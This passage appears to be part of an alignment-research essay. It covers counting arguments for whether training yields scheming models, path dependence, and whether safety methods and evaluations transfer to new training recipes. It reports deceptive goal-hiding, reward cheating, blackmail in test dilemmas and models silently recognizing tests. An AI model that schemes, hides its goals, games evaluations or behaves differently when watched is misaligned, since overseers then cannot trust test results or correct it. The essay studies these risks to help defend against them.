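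If training has low path dependence, runs end with the same kind of solution whatever happens along the way, and the outcome depends on which solutions the recipe favors overall. Hubinger argued that a preference for simple solutions could then favor deception. A model that shares its developers' goals must store those goals, which may be complicated. A deceptive model can have almost any simple long-term goal and work out from it that it should behave as the developers want. A preference for fast computation works against deception, since the deceptive model has to do that extra reasoning.

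Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming examines a related counting argument. Many long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, but developers intend comparatively few goals. If nothing else distinguishes the two groups, the model is more likely to end up with a goal from the larger one. Carlsmith gave this argument some weight, but thought the difference in simplicity between the two kinds of goals was probably small and the extra reasoning scheming requires counted against it.

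A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the inductive bias. Suppose a recipe halves the probability of a solution for each extra bit needed to describe it. The intended goal takes 20 bits, so its weight is 2⁻²⁰. There are 1,024 possible scheming goals of 15 bits each, and the extra reasoning costs the equivalent of another 10 bits. Their combined weight is

1,024 × 2⁻¹⁵ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁵

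Scheming is then 32 times as likely as the intended goal. If a different recipe penalizes computation more heavily, with a penalty of 20 bits for the extra reasoning instead of 10, the combined weight falls to 2⁻²⁵ and the intended goal is 32 times as likely as scheming. The number of possible goals is the same in both cases, and only the recipe's bias has changed.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope raised a similar objection to counting arguments in 2024. Of the functions that fit a network's training data, far more fail on new data than succeed, so the same kind of counting would predict that networks never generalize. They do generalize, because training does not choose among functions at random. This is a strong objection to using the count alone, but it relies on observations of existing recipes.

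If path dependence is high, developers using a recipe nobody has studied would have to examine the training run itself, including whether the model understood its situation before it acquired the intended goal. Moving reinforcement learning earlier could change which comes first. If path dependence is low, developers could measure the new recipe's biases in smaller runs and expect similar results each time, as long as the biases did not change with scale. The counting argument would apply unchanged, but developers would have less evidence about whether the recipe's biases outweigh it. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25%, but only for sufficiently capable, goal-directed models trained with something like standard methods. For an unfamiliar recipe, the estimate should be less certain, though not necessarily higher.

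Nobody knows how path-dependent the training of large models is. *Steering RL Training*, which compares ways of preventing models from cheating for reward, reports that researchers need several random seeds to judge whether a method works. This suggests some path dependence in reinforcement learning. The small differences between schedules in Zhang's experiment suggest less path dependence in narrow fine-tuning. Neither experiment involved deception of the kind Hubinger described.

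The good behavior of current models is also relevant evidence. In *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that people who became more worried after Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved strangely should become less worried when later assistants behave reasonably. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2025) also considers most current language models fairly well aligned, but he is still very worried about future ones. The two views are compatible if the good behavior depends on training recipes that developers may soon replace.

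### Whether safety research transfers

Safety researchers disagree about how much of their work on language models would still be useful for systems built differently. One reason to expect it to transfer is that many tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, so researchers can run them unchanged on a new system. They can also repeat experiments that deliberately train a flaw into a model to check whether their methods detect it. Interpretability methods that break a model's activity into a few active parts might work on other architectures, particularly if capable models form similar representations. Well-aligned language models could also help train and monitor their successors.

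Research on written reasoning would transfer worst, because another system might not write out its reasoning. Even people who expect findings to transfer caution that a different kind of system might generalize differently. For example, a questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about the new system. Flaws that researchers deliberately train into it might also differ more from accidental ones than they do in language models.

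A second dispute is whether a new paradigm would invalidate earlier safety work. One side points out that much technical progress comes from many small improvements that combine easily. A better data filter usually helps no matter which optimizer is used, and a new architecture can keep most parts of an old one. On this view, safety research may accumulate in the same way, and methods like today's might last until AI systems can take over the research.

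The other side replies that small improvements combine well in deep learning because someone had already solved its central problem. No one has yet solved the central problem of aligning systems much more capable than people, so work on smaller problems might not fit the eventual solution. These critics also doubt that people can hand the problem to AI systems. Such a system might produce alignment methods that convince its human reviewers but fail after the next change of paradigm, and the reviewers would need to understand generalization themselves to notice the flaw.

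Both sides accept that extremely advanced systems will probably not resemble today's, so they disagree mainly about timing. In AI-run searches, agents have mostly recombined known techniques, which supports the gradual view for now. But there is better evidence that parts combine easily in their effects on loss than in their effects on behavior. The two models with identical fine-tuning but different values show that one stage of training can change the effect of another. A series of small, familiar edits could therefore weaken a safety method without a change of paradigm.

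### Rerunning a test and trusting its result

Running a test on a new model doesn't establish that the result predicts the model's behavior elsewhere. *Broadening the training set for alignment* uses the example of a network that recognizes forks. Most current evaluations differ only a little from training, like testing the network on a new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below against a light, is a much harder test. Asking a system trained as a chatbot to run large parts of the world would be a leap of that kind.

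In one of Kutasov's experiments, a change in training made a test less informative. Training on dilemmas similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from that training data, the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. The test was unchanged, but a low score had become a less reliable sign of good behavior in other situations. Recipe search could cause the same problem without anyone intending it, if agents keep whatever edit lowers the score.

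A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, in which measurements of the model's internal activity detected this awareness in 29% of transcripts, while the model mentioned it in only about 1%. Suppressing that awareness modestly increased bad behavior. A new recipe could make models better at recognizing tests, or less likely to mention that they recognize them, which would make the same test score weaker evidence of good behavior.

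Developers can check whether an old test still works on models trained with a new recipe. They would use the recipe to train several small models that differ in known ways, for instance by rewarding cheating in some and not in others. They would then see whether the test ranks the models in the same order as their behavior in very different situations does. Training each model with several random seeds would show whether the recipe gives consistent results. Developers would have to repeat the check on larger models, because a small model may be unable to recognize a test or hide a goal. The check would also take time, so if AI-run search changes recipes every few weeks, developers could be relying on tests that they last checked several recipes ago.
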